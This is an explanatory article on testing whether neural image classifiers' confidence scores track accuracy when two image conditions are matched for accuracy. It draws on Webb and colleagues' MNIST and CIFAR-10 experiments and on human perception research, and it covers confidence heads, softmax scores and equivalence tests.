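# Do neural image classifiers' confidence scores track accuracy when accuracy is held equal across image conditions?

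## Why compare confidence at equal accuracy

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits. Many classifiers give each label a confidence score between 0 and 1, which represents the probability that the label is right. Engineers can use these scores to decide which labels to accept and which to have a person check, so it matters whether the scores track accuracy or only some feature of the image that usually goes with accuracy. One way to test this is to compare the scores on two sets of images that look different but that the classifier labels with equal accuracy.

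Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, built such a pair from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They multiplied the pixel values of each image by a contrast factor, then added random noise to every pixel. One set had fainter digits (contrast 0.27) and less noise (level 1), while the other had stronger digits (contrast 0.54) and more noise (level 2). At each noise level, they tried 500 contrast settings and chose the one at which 100 separately trained networks averaged about 55% accuracy, halfway between chance (10%) and a perfect score. The same networks averaged 96.3% on clean digits.

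Should the confidence scores differ between the two sets? Individual digits will get different scores, because some are more legible than others. But if the score is a probability of being right, its average ought to come out near 0.55 in both. Suppose instead that a classifier averages 0.65 on the strong digits and 0.45 on the faint ones. Pool the two sets and the mean score is 0.55, a perfect match with accuracy, while a user who only ever has strong digits in heavy noise gets scores that are ten points too high. (The networks of Webb and colleagues did lean this way, with higher confidence for the strong digits.)

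### How a network arrives at a confidence score

A neural network passes the pixel values through a stack of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies some simple nonlinear function to the results. The last layer yields one number per class. These numbers are the logits, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. Logits can take any value, including negative ones, so they need converting before anyone can read them as probabilities. The softmax function does this by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

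pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

where zₖ is the logit for class k and n is the number of classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. When there are only two classes a single logit z is enough, and the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns it into the probability of one of them: 0.5 at z = 0, 0.88 at z = 2.

The size of the logits matters as well as their order. Doubling the three logits above to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the label the same but raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87. Any image property that scales up all the logits together will therefore raise the top probability, whether or not the label has become more reliable.

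That top probability can serve as the confidence score. Another option is the output of a confidence head, an extra output layer trained to predict whether the classifier's label is correct. Webb and colleagues used a confidence head for the digits. Either score is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of answers given 70% confidence are right.

One more concept comes from the study of human perception. Call the internal value from which the network derives its label the evidence. In a two-class task, many images of each class produce two overlapping distributions of evidence, and the network makes errors where they overlap. The measure d′ (read "d-prime") is the distance between the means of the two distributions in units of their standard deviation. For a person, whose internal evidence nobody can read off directly, experimenters estimate d′ from the answers. If the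 task is to tell left tilts from right tilts,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the share of left-tilted patterns that the person calls left, the false alarm rate is the share of right-tilted patterns that the person also calls left, and z (here not a logit) converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Hits of 69% and false alarms of 31% give a d′ of 1.

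Two conditions can have the same d′ even when their evidence differs considerably. In one condition, the class means might lie at −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 2, and in another, at −2 and +2 with a standard deviation of 4. Both have a d′ of 1, and a cut at zero labels 69% of cases correctly in both. If confidence is high whenever the evidence lies more than 3 units from zero, it is high on 18% of trials in the first condition and 51% in the second. Samaha and Denison (2022), in *The positive evidence bias in perceptual confidence is unlikely post-decisional*, describe how this could happen in human viewers if the means and spreads of the evidence grow together while the cut-offs for confidence stay the same. Webb and colleagues matched accuracy instead of d′ because a task with ten digits has no single d′.

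### What an ordinary correlation misses

The obvious check on a confidence score is whether it rises with accuracy, and it nearly always does. In *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, a review of experiments on people, Rahnev (2026) notes that raising the contrast of a display increases both accuracy and confidence, and that adding noise lowers both.

That makes the check easy to pass for the wrong reason. A "confidence score" could measure only contrast, or how strongly the digit stands out, and take no account of whether the label is right. On images with a fixed amount of noise and a wide range of contrasts, this score would still correlate strongly with accuracy, because strong digits would get high scores and mostly correct labels, while faint ones would get low scores and many wrong labels. A larger test set of the same kind would only make the estimate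 of that correlation more precise. On the matched pair, though, the score would be twice as high for the strong digits as for the faint ones, at identical accuracy.

Finding that a system is overconfident on average is of limited use. Early research on human calibration found much overconfidence and some underconfidence, but Rahnev points out that a general tendency to give high or low ratings could explain much of it. Comparing two conditions cancels out that tendency. If a classifier adds 0.1 to every score in both sets, the difference between the two means stays the same. This difference (mean confidence for the strong set minus mean confidence for the faint set, at equal accuracy) is the confidence gap.

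### Where the test came from

Psychologists found mismatches of this sort in people long before anyone looked for them in classifiers. According to Rahnev, perhaps the first came from a memory experiment that Tulving published in 1981. People studied a series of images and later had to pick the studied image from a pair. When the wrong option closely resembled the right one, they were more accurate but less confident than when it resembled some other image they had studied. Tulving treated this as a side result. In perception, such research became common only in the early 2010s, and Rahnev now counts well over 50 studies.

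Much of the reason for comparing confidence at equal accuracy goes back to *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision* (Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman, 2012). Participants watched a cloud of moving dots for 700 milliseconds, judged whether it drifted up or down, and then marked their confidence on a continuous scale. On any trial, random fluctuations in the dots added a little extra motion in one direction or the other. The experimenters examined which fluctuations went with which responses, rather than setting up a strong and a weak condition. Extra motion in the chosen direction and missing motion in the other direction affected the choice about equally. Confidence depended mostly on motion in the chosen direction, and evidence for the rejected answer hardly mattered. A second experiment, on which of two flickering patches was brighter, gave the same pattern.

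The statistical evidence for this was weak. In the dot experiment, the asymmetry had a t value of 1.84 with 18 degrees of freedom, which passes the usual 5% threshold only on a one-sided test. The test in the brightness experiment included only five participants (four degrees of freedom). But Mazor, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (*Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination*, 2023) replicated the finding for choices between two options, though they found an opposite asymmetry when people judged whether any signal was present.

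Mazor and colleagues also have a homely example of why the asymmetry is odd. Someone who concludes that there are more ants in the kitchen than in the living room should care about the difference between the two counts. The total number of ants in the house is beside the point. (It would matter for a different question, namely whether ants are nesting in the house.) Write P for the evidence in favour of the chosen answer and N for the evidence against it, and let confidence depend on the difference with weight a and on the total with weight b:

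a(P − N) + b(P + N) = (a + b)P − (a − b)N

Any positive b makes P count for more than N, and when b equals a, N has no effect. Saying that confidence overweights the favourable evidence is therefore equivalent to saying that it rises with the total evidence. An experiment can test for this by raising the evidence for both answers at once, keeping the choice equally hard, and checking whether confidence rises.

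Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau (2015), in *Does perceptual confidence facilitate cognitive control?*, compared confidence at equal accuracy using striped patterns called gratings. They laid a left-tilted grating over a right-tilted one, added noise, and showed the result to 24 students for 33 milliseconds. The students judged which tilt had the higher contrast and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. The weaker grating had 35% of the stronger one's contrast in one condition and 70% in the other. The choice is harder at 70%, so the experimenters strengthened the higher-contrast grating relative to the noise, separately for each student, until accuracy was about 84% in both conditions. They also included a harder version of each condition. Mean confidence was 2.42 in the 70% condition and 2.17 in the 35% condition, although the condition had no overall effect on d′, a measure of how well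 the students could tell which tilt had the higher contrast.

Sensitivity (d′) fell by 0.77 from the easy to the difficult trials for the weak displays, but by only 0.47 for the strong ones. If the overall averages match, d′ for the strong displays must have been about 0.15 lower than for the weak ones on the easy trials and about 0.15 higher on the difficult ones, so sensitivity was not exactly equal at either difficulty level.

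The closest human counterpart to the digit images is Samaha and Denison's experiment, which used a single grating with no competing stimulus. They placed a faint grating in noise of 50% contrast and a stronger one in noise of 100% contrast, and adjusted both gratings so that each person was about 75% correct. The gratings' average contrasts were 2.33% and 4.35%, so doubling the noise required nearly double the signal, much as it did for the networks. People were more confident about the stronger grating in the heavier noise. This was still true when the picture stayed on screen until they responded and they gave their answer and confidence with a single key press, so fading memory or second thoughts are unlikely to explain the difference.

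### Stronger displays that lower confidence

One experiment came out differently. Boldt, de Gardelle and Yeung (2017), in *The Impact of Evidence Reliability on Sensitivity and Bias in Decision Confidence*, showed 20 people eight coloured shapes and asked whether the average colour was more red or more blue. In some displays, the average was close to purple and the shapes were similar in hue. Others had a stronger signal but more variability, because the average was much further from purple and the hues were widely scattered. People were less confident about the second kind.

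Boldt and colleagues matched the two kinds of display on response time divided by accuracy, but accuracy still differed. Error rates were 11.9% for the strong, scattered displays and 14.9% for the weak, uniform ones. People were therefore less confident on the displays they judged more accurately, which makes the result harder to dismiss. They were also slower on those displays, and slowness could itself lower confidence. But confidence still dropped in the ten participants whose response times for correct answers did not reliably differ between the two kinds. People's overall confidence fell, but they did not become measurably worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Boldt and colleagues conclude that viewers treat visible scatter as a sign of unreliable evidence.

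Spence, Dux and Arnold (2016), in *Signal Variability Undermines Confidence in Visual Perception*, found something similar when people judged the average orientation of a display. With accuracy held at about 70%, they were less confident when the orientations were more spread out. Spence's group had earlier found the same result with directions of motion.

Confidence can rise even when the viewer can see the scatter. In another experiment in Rahnev's review, by Herce Castañón and colleagues in 2019, raising both the contrast of a group of striped patches and the spread of their orientations made people more confident at matched accuracy. Rahnev regards the reversals as exceptions to a well-replicated effect and has no settled explanation for them. One suggestion is that people discount extreme items when they average, though later modelling indicates that this may not be enough to explain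 the reversals. Anyone testing a classifier therefore needs to measure the direction of the gap rather than assume it.

### The trouble with "positive evidence"

Some researchers describe these experiments in terms of "volatility", others in terms of "energy", and many call them "positive evidence" manipulations. Rahnev objects to the last name because it also refers to a theory that confidence depends only on the evidence for the chosen answer, not the evidence against it. Using one name for both the change to the images and the supposed computation can make a confidence gap look like direct proof of the computation, even though other mechanisms can produce the same gap. For instance, *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming, 2026) derives a similar pattern from Bayesian confidence estimates with many possible answers.

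The name also describes the images poorly. Koizumi and colleagues raised the contrast of both gratings, so "negative evidence manipulation" would fit equally well, as Rahnev observes of such experiments generally. Koizumi and colleagues also note an ambiguity in the term "positive evidence". They use it to mean evidence for the *correct* answer, while Zylberberg and colleagues use it to mean evidence for the *chosen* one. The definitions conflict when the viewer makes a mistake, because the stronger grating is then positive evidence on the first definition and negative evidence on the second. At 55% accuracy, that would affect nearly half of trials.

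Rahnev proposes calling any change that strengthens the stimulus without favouring one answer an "overall-strength manipulation", and keeping "positive evidence" for the computation. Rahnev has a stake in the dispute, as he supports a rival explanation, and co-authored with Shekhar *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* (2024), which reports the same kind of gap in three network designs. But separate names would be justified even if the positive-evidence rule turned out to be true. In the neutral vocabulary, the faint digits in lighter noise are the low-strength condition and the strong digits in heavier noise are the high-strength condition. Webb and colleagues call these "low PE" and "high PE".

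## Training a network to predict whether it is right

The digit classifier of Webb and colleagues computes its label and its confidence score from the same short list of numbers. A stack of layers called the encoder produces this list from the image's pixels. An output layer called the classification head converts the list into ten class probabilities, and the confidence head converts it into the confidence score, a number between 0 and 1.

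For the digits, the encoder starts with three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. The last layer has 100 units, so the encoder turns each digit into 100 numbers. Webb and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and cars. Photographs are harder to classify, so their encoder is a residual network with 55 layers. Residual networks have shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to its output, which makes networks with many layers easier to train. This encoder turns each photograph into 64 numbers.

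### One training step

The training target for the confidence head is 1 when the network labels an image correctly and 0 when it doesn't, so labeling a noisy 4 as a 9 gives a target of 0. *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Model of Decision Confidence* (Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, explains that the program first checks whether the label is correct, then uses the result as an ordinary yes-or-no target. Nobody has to annotate the images with confidence levels, because the program can work out the targets from the correct class labels.

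The program then computes two losses, which are numbers that training tries to make small. The classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. The confidence loss is the binary cross-entropy:

L = −[t log c + (1 − t) log(1 − c)]

where t is the target (1 or 0), c is the confidence score and the logarithms are natural. A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the label is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. The program adds the two losses and adjusts all the weights by backpropagation, a procedure that works out how a small change in each weight would alter the total. The confidence loss therefore changes the encoder as well as the confidence head.

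The digit networks trained for five epochs on 60,000 images, and the CIFAR-10 networks trained for 164 epochs on 50,000 images, with contrast and noise varying throughout. In 2026, Kozyra and colleagues used the same digit encoder and two heads but varied the number of digit classes from two to ten.

### Why this loss asks for a probability

Every target is 0 or 1, yet the best score usually lies somewhere in between. Imagine 100 inputs that all produce exactly the same internal description, of which the network labels 70 correctly. The confidence head cannot tell them apart, so it has to give all of them the same score c. Its average loss is

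−[0.7 log c + 0.3 log(1 − c)]

which comes to 0.611 at a confidence of 0.7 and 0.765 at 0.9. Being too cautious costs something too: at 0.5 the loss is 0.693. In general, if the network is right with probability p, the slope of the average loss is −p/c + (1 − p)/(1 − c). This is zero only at c = p, and the loss rises on either side.

Not every loss has this property. Suppose the program penalised the plain distance between score and target instead. The average penalty in the example would be 0.7(1 − c) + 0.3c, or 0.7 − 0.4c, which is lowest at c = 1. Training would then push the head towards complete certainty whenever the label was right more often than not. (Squared distance is fine, and does lead to 0.7.)

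The optimal score, however, is the probability of being right *given the internal description*, and the encoder may have discarded some of the information in the image. If it discards the noise level, for example, some strong digits in heavy noise and some faint digits in light noise can get the same 100 numbers. If the network labels 50% of these strong digits and 90% of these faint ones correctly, and both kinds are equally common in training, the best score for all of them is 0.7. That score matches their overall accuracy but is 20 points too high for the strong digits and 20 points too low for the faint ones. If the strong digits were three times as common as the faint ones, the best score would be 0.6.

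Training the confidence head longer cannot recover information that the encoder has discarded. Training the two together helps somewhat, because the encoder can lower the confidence loss by keeping information that helps predict mistakes. This does not guarantee that the encoder will keep it, since the classification loss also shapes the same 100 numbers that the encoder outputs.

### Learning when to decline

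Webb and colleagues also trained a version without confidence targets. It learned to decide whether a striped grating tilted 5 degrees to the left or to the right by reinforcement, receiving rewards instead of being shown the correct answers. It could choose left, choose right or opt out. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned nothing, and opting out earned a smaller, guaranteed reward.

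If the reward for opting out is 0.75, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 0.75. To maximize its reward, the network therefore has to separate images above that threshold from images below it. But an untrained network is right about half the time, so if the opt-out reward were fixed at 0.75, the network would do best by always opting out and would get no practice at answering. Webb and colleagues therefore started the reward at 0.5. After each batch, they reset it to the network's accuracy on the images it had just answered, up to a maximum of 0.75.

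The learning method, called actor-critic, uses two output layers on top of the encoder, an actor and a critic. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The critic predicts the reward. The actor's loss is −log(pₐ) × δ, where pₐ is the probability of the chosen action and δ is the actual reward minus the predicted reward. If the critic predicts 0.6 and the reward is 1, δ is +0.4 and training makes that action more likely on similar images. If the reward is 0, δ is −0.6 and the action becomes less likely.

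The opt-out rate then serves as an inverse measure of confidence. It is much coarser than a confidence score, because the network gives an answer both when its chance of being right is 76% and when it is 99%. The rate can also differ between two equally hard conditions even if the network estimates its chances correctly. Suppose every image in one condition offers a 76% chance of a right answer, while in the other condition half the images offer 100% and half offer 52%. If the network answered every image, its accuracy would be 76% in both conditions. But a network that estimated these chances exactly would never opt out in the first condition and would opt out half the time in the second. A difference in opt-out rates is therefore weaker evidence of miscalibration than a difference in mean confidence scores.

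### Other ways to get a confidence score

The simplest option is the top softmax probability (or, with two classes, the larger of the two sigmoid probabilities), which needs no extra head. The classification loss rewards accurate probabilities for the same reason the confidence loss does, but in practice the scores are often too high. The ten-class image classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026) had a mean top probability of 0.981 on 1,000 images, while its accuracy was 92.4%. Temperature scaling, which rescales the logits after training, can partly correct this overconfidence.

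Researchers can also train the head afterwards. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, froze a finished classifier, which kept its predicted labels unchanged, and trained a separate head, ConfidNet, on its second-to-last layer. ConfidNet has five layers, and a follow-up, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), found that making it deeper did not help.

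Corbière and colleagues also changed the target. ConfidNet learns to predict the softmax probability that the classifier gave to the *true* class. If the classifier gives a handwritten 4 a probability of 0.6 of being a 9 and 0.3 of being a 4, the target is 0.3. The target is graded, so a near miss counts differently from a bad mistake. The classifier's label is always right when the true-class probability is above 0.5 and, with ten classes, always wrong when it is below 0.1. Between those values, it can be either. On CIFAR-10, the graded target was better for detecting errors (49.94%) than right-or-wrong targets (47.95%), and both beat the top softmax probability (45.36%). These figures combine the share of errors that are flagged with the share of flagged labels that are wrong.

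The graded target has a serious drawback for testing whether confidence tracks accuracy. A head trained perfectly on it outputs the average probability the classifier gives the true class, which may not equal the probability that the classifier is right. For example, if a two-class classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.6 on every image, it is always right, but the target is always 0.6. The head would therefore copy the classifier's miscalibration and output 0.6 at 100% accuracy.

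| Source of the score | Training target | Best possible output | Effect on the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | True class | Probability that the chosen class is right | None |
| Confidence head, joint training | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | Probability of being right | Changes the shared encoder |
| Confidence head, frozen classifier | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | Probability of being right | None |
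| True-class head, frozen classifier | Softmax probability of the true class | Average true-class probability | None |

(Every "best possible output" in the table is relative to the internal description that the layer receives.)

### Which approach performs best

ConfidNet's advantage did not hold up well in wider tests. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared a dozen scores on several image collections, including images unlike the training data. It measured the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all acceptance cut-offs. On wildlife photographs, this was 6.2% for the top softmax probability and 14.3% for ConfidNet. ConfidNet did better on a biomedical collection, with 0.5% against 1.0%. None of the published alternatives beat the softmax scores across the whole range of tests. *Failure Detection in Medical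 Image Classification* (2022) reached the same conclusion for medical images.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make softmax scores look worse than they are. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many very high probabilities to exactly 1, which erases their order. For a large CIFAR-10 classifier, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, from 85.9% to 94.9% (guessing gives 50%). Anyone who compares a confidence head with softmax should check for this rounding first.

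Confidence scores for image classifiers have improved only a little since then. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested 19 scores that need no retraining, using ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and altered versions of it. Their own score, CANARY, combines the top softmax probability, which gets 70% to 95% of the weight, with a measure of how unusual the image's internal features are for the class the network chose. CANARY was the best score in 308 of 385 tests, but the gains were small. Average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on one network and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 on a weaker one.

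Adding a feature-distance score does not always help, and in *ShiftGuard* it made error detection worse. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that elaborate alternatives have rarely outperformed the simple scores. The top softmax probability, perhaps with a well-chosen feature score added, therefore seems to be the best current choice for spotting errors in ordinary image classification. But Shin and Kim did not include a trained confidence head in their ranking, so one might still do better.

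Trained heads have done much better in some related fields. In *$TCP_\alpha$*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a head on a frozen classifier that identifies ragas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music. The head reached an AUROC of 99.5%, against 83.6% for the top softmax probability. On recordings from a different collection, it fell to 62.6%, against 80.6% for softmax, and recovered only after further training on 5% of the labelled new recordings. In 3D vision, *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) found that a learned probe predicted a network's failures far better than the network's own confidence output. Among cases with similar confidence, that output was nearly useless for predicting failures, but the probe still worked.

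These comparisons all measure how well a method ranks right answers above wrong ones. Halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged but make the scores inaccurate as probabilities. Good ranking is therefore no reason to expect equal mean confidence in two equally hard conditions. A simple head trained on right-or-wrong targets remains a sensible choice for testing that, even though it doesn't come first in any of the comparisons.

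### When there are too few mistakes to learn from

A confidence head needs examples of the classifier's mistakes to learn from, but a powerful classifier may make hardly any on its training images. One CIFAR-100 network trained by Corbière and colleagues correctly classified 95.6% of its training images but only 66.0% of held-out images. A head that learned only the overall success rate on the training images would give new images scores near 0.96, about 30 percentage points above the network's accuracy on them.

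In *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) found that ImageNet heads trained with several standard losses, including binary cross-entropy, accepted nearly all the classifier's right predictions and nearly all its wrong ones. About 84% of the predictions were right, so a head that accepted every prediction would be correct about 84% of the time without detecting any errors. A head should therefore be tested on how many wrong predictions it flags, using images that neither it nor the classifier was trained on.

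Training the head on held-out images, the obvious remedy, can leave it even fewer mistakes to learn from. Corbière and colleagues held out 10% of the data for this. Their error-detection measure barely changed on CIFAR-100 but fell from 43.9% to 34.2% on MNIST. The MNIST classifier was over 97% accurate, so 6,000 held-out digits would contain fewer than 180 errors.

Making the training images harder also produces mistakes. Webb and colleagues drew new contrast and noise values each time an image came up, so the network could misclassify a digit it had previously got right. The digit networks should therefore have kept making plenty of errors. This is less certain for CIFAR-10, where the noise was much milder and the network went through the photographs 164 times, so comparing training and test accuracy matters more there.

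Another remedy is to show the head a larger share of mistakes. Singh and colleagues had about eight right answers for every wrong one, and got their best results with batches where the ratio was about two to one. Their head used a graded target, and they wanted a good ranking rather than a probability. With right-or-wrong targets, this rebalancing distorts the scores. Cutting the ratio from 8.1 to 2.2 multiplies the predicted odds of being right by 0.27, so an input with a 70% chance of a right label would get a score of about 0.39. Dividing the predicted odds by the same factor corrects this.

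### Targets that move during training

With joint training, the confidence target for an image changes whenever the classifier's prediction goes from wrong to right or back. The same digit may have a target of 0 in the first pass and 1 in the third. A ten-class network starts at about 10% accuracy, so about 90% of the targets are 0 at first. By the end, most may be 1. If training stops while the classifier is still improving quickly, the confidence scores can be too low because the confidence head hasn't yet adjusted to the newer targets.

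Plotting mean confidence and accuracy on held-out images after each pass would show such a lag as a gap between the two curves. A more direct test is to freeze the classifier at the end and train only the head for longer, so that the targets for any given set of noisy images stop changing. If the scores then shift noticeably, the head had not finished learning, which might partly explain a confidence gap measured earlier.

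### Confidence training that changes the classifier

Adding a confidence loss can also change which images the network labels correctly. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) provides the clearest example, a method that gives the network hints during training. The lower the network's confidence score c, the more the program shifts the class probabilities towards the correct answer before it computes the classification loss. But lowering c also increases a penalty in the training loss, −λ log c, where λ sets the penalty's weight.

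Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.2. Without a hint, the loss is 1.61. At a confidence of 0.5, the hint raises the probability to 0.6 and the classification loss falls to 0.51. With λ = 1 the penalty is 0.69, so the total is 1.20, which is lower than the loss without the hint. DeVries and Taylor gave hints only half the time because they found that networks sometimes relied on them instead of learning difficult distinctions between classes. They also countered the opposite problem, in which confidence drifted to 1 for every input, by adjusting λ during training. Once a network stopped making mistakes on its training images, it began to give low confidence to images that should have been easy.

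The two-headed network of Webb and colleagues gives no hints during training, so it doesn't have this shortcut. But its confidence loss still changes the shared encoder, and therefore the predicted labels. One can measure this effect by training the same network from the same starting weights without the confidence loss and comparing accuracy in each image condition. Freezing the classifier avoids the problem, but its encoder was never trained to keep information about the classifier's mistakes. Corbière and colleagues used the original encoder to produce the labels and trained a second copy only for confidence, which raised their error-detection measure by one to two points.

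Changing the classifier can also distort comparisons between scores. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a method that harms accuracy may add mistakes that are easy to detect, and so appear better at detecting mistakes. In a test at equal accuracy, image settings that are equally hard for one network may also stop being equally hard after its encoder changes. If confidence training raised accuracy from 55% to 58% on strong digits in heavy noise and left it at 55% on faint digits, a confidence gap of 0.03 between the two would be correct. The settings therefore have to be matched after all training is finished, using the network that produces the scores.

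## Making two image conditions equally hard

Experimenters cannot tell from pixel values alone how hard an image will be for a particular network, so they find equally hard settings by trial. They choose a target accuracy and fix two noise levels. At each noise level, they test many contrasts on images held out from training and keep the contrast that brings accuracy closest to the target. Then they check both settings on new images.

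Webb and colleagues matched accuracy at the midpoint between chance and perfect performance, which is 55% for the ten digits and would be 75% for two classes. Near either end of that scale, large changes in the images barely change accuracy, so a match there is weak evidence that two conditions are equally hard. They used the lowest and highest noise levels from training. At each noise level, they tested 500 contrasts, running all 10,000 test digits through all 100 networks at each contrast, for a total of a billion classifications. With noise of 1, accuracy rose from 10% at contrast 0, where the digit is invisible, to 55% at contrast 0.27, so each step in contrast added about a third of a percentage point on average.

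| | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Tilted gratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| Noise levels | 1 and 2 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 1 |
| Contrasts searched | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 1 |
| Contrasts chosen | 0.27 and 0.54 | 0.08 and 0.16 | 0.30 and 0.48 |
| Contrasts in training | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 |

To keep accuracy equal, doubling the noise required double the contrast in the digits and photographs, but only 1.6 times the contrast in the gratings. Keeping the ratio of contrast to noise constant therefore can't replace the search. The table also shows a flaw in the CIFAR-10 pair, where the faint photographs have a contrast of 0.08, slightly below the lowest used in training. The two conditions therefore differ in familiarity as well as in strength.

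To match accuracy for the grating networks, Webb and colleagues ignored the opt-out option and scored whichever of "left" and "right" the network rated more likely. Otherwise they would have matched accuracy only on the images where the network did not opt out, and the selection of those images depends on the network's confidence.

The search and the final check both used the official test set, with no separate images described for the check. A search keeps the contrast whose measured accuracy is closest to the target, so part of the match may be luck, and measuring again on the same digits cannot reveal all of that luck. Searching on 5,000 test digits and checking on the other 5,000 would solve this.

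### Three ways to raise the strength

Researchers can vary overall signal strength while holding accuracy equal by raising pixel noise along with contrast, or by strengthening a competing signal and leaving the noise alone. To test the second method, Webb and colleagues trained each network to tell two classes apart, such as 4s and 6s, then tested it on images containing one of each. Each pixel took the brighter of the two digits' values, and the right answer was the digit with the higher contrast. That contrast was 0.5 in the low-strength condition and 1 in the high-strength condition. They searched 500 contrasts for the weaker digit and found that 0.27 and 0.70, respectively, gave 75% accuracy. The noise stayed at 1.5 throughout, so a change in added noise could not explain a difference in confidence between the conditions.

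The networks had never seen two digits in one image, however. The CIFAR-10 version went further from the training data, with noise of 0.6 when training had stopped at 0.2. (Its weaker pictures had contrasts of 0.32 and 0.67.)

A third construction spreads the uncertainty over several items. Shekhar and Rahnev used it in one of the three grating tasks in *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*. The network sees eight small gratings and has to judge their average tilt. Raising the contrast makes each grating clearer, while scattering the tilts makes the average harder to judge. The other two tasks use superimposed gratings and a single noisy grating. Each task has three strength levels instead of two, which can show whether confidence rises steadily. These are the settings for the smallest of their networks, which has four layers:

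| Task | What rises along with contrast | Low strength | Middle | High strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight gratings | Scatter of the tilts | 0.20 with 7.35° | 0.25 with 21.28° | 0.30 with 27.28° |
| Two superimposed gratings | Contrast of the weaker grating | 0.2 with 0.168 | 0.4 with 0.375 | 0.6 with 0.575 |
| One grating | Pixel noise | 0.05 with 0.42 | 0.10 with 0.82 | 0.15 with 1.21 |

They instead fixed the contrast and varied the other quantity, first in large steps to find the region between 65% and 75% accuracy, then in small steps to reach 70%. Because a program draws the gratings, they could generate 1,000 test images per level instead of reusing a fixed collection. In the eight-grating task, though, training covered scatter only up to 20°, so the two stronger levels in the table are outside the training range.

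### Matched on average, mismatched one by one

Webb and colleagues chose one pair of contrasts for all 100 networks. Suppose one network scores 58% on the strong digits and 52% on the faint ones, and another does the reverse. Their average accuracy is 55% on both sets, but if confidence tracks accuracy, the first network's confidence should be 6 points higher on the strong digits and the second's 6 points lower. These mismatches cancel in the average confidence gap, but not in a count of how many networks show a gap or in a test of the one classifier that will be used.

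The settings needed to reach a given accuracy can differ widely between network designs. Shekhar and Rahnev also tested VGG-19 and ResNet-50, two much deeper standard networks. For a single grating at contrast 0.15, the noise that brought accuracy down to 70% was 1.21 for the four-layer network, 0.715 for VGG-19 and 0.607 for ResNet-50. They therefore searched for a setting separately for each design, but used the same one for all 25 copies of a design.

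The safest approach is to search for the contrasts separately for each network. This doesn't require testing 500 contrasts, because one can test a few and interpolate between them. Webb and colleagues interpolated in a similar way in another experiment to reach a chosen d′.

### How far luck can move an accuracy score

Even a perfect match will look slightly off in a finite test. If a network is right with probability p on each of N independent images, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

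√(p(1 − p) / N)

The standard error of measured accuracy is 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 images at 70% accuracy and 0.5 points for 10,000 images at 55%. Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, which covers tests of language models, that the standard error of the difference between two such measurements is larger by a factor of √2 if the two sets of items are independent. That gives 2.0 points in the first case and 0.7 in the second. With 1,000 images per condition, a single network's measured accuracy can easily differ by 3 points between two equally hard conditions.

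### Why a non-significant difference is not a match

Both research groups used significance tests across networks to check whether accuracy was matched. In Webb and colleagues' contrast-and-noise experiments, the p-values for the accuracy difference were 0.42 for digits, 0.48 for photographs and 0.97 for gratings. Shekhar and Rahnev ran nine such tests, one for each network design and grating task, and got p-values from 0.07 to 0.93. All of these are above the usual 0.05 threshold. But as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a high p-value can mean that the difference is tiny or that the test was too weak to find it. The value of 0.07, for the four-layer network on superimposed gratings, gives little assurance that accuracy was equal in that case.

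An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The researcher first states a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then tries to rule out anything bigger. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. With D for the measured difference, m for the margin and SE for the standard error of D, they compute

(D + m) / SE and (D − m) / SE

With a large sample and a 5% significance level, the conditions count as equivalent if the first value is above 1.645 and the second is below −1.645. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m.

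Suppose a network scores 55.4% on strong digits and 54.9% on faint ones, and we count the conditions as equally hard if their accuracies differ by less than 2 points. With 10,000 independent images per condition, the standard error of the difference is 0.70 points and the 90% interval runs from −0.7 to 1.7, which is inside the margin. With 1,000 images per condition, the same scores give an interval from −3.2 to 4.2, which extends beyond the margin, so the match is unproven. An ordinary significance test gives p = 0.48 for the large sample and p = 0.82 for the small one. The small sample's p-value is higher only because its estimate is less precise, so a high p-value is not proof that the conditions are equally hard.

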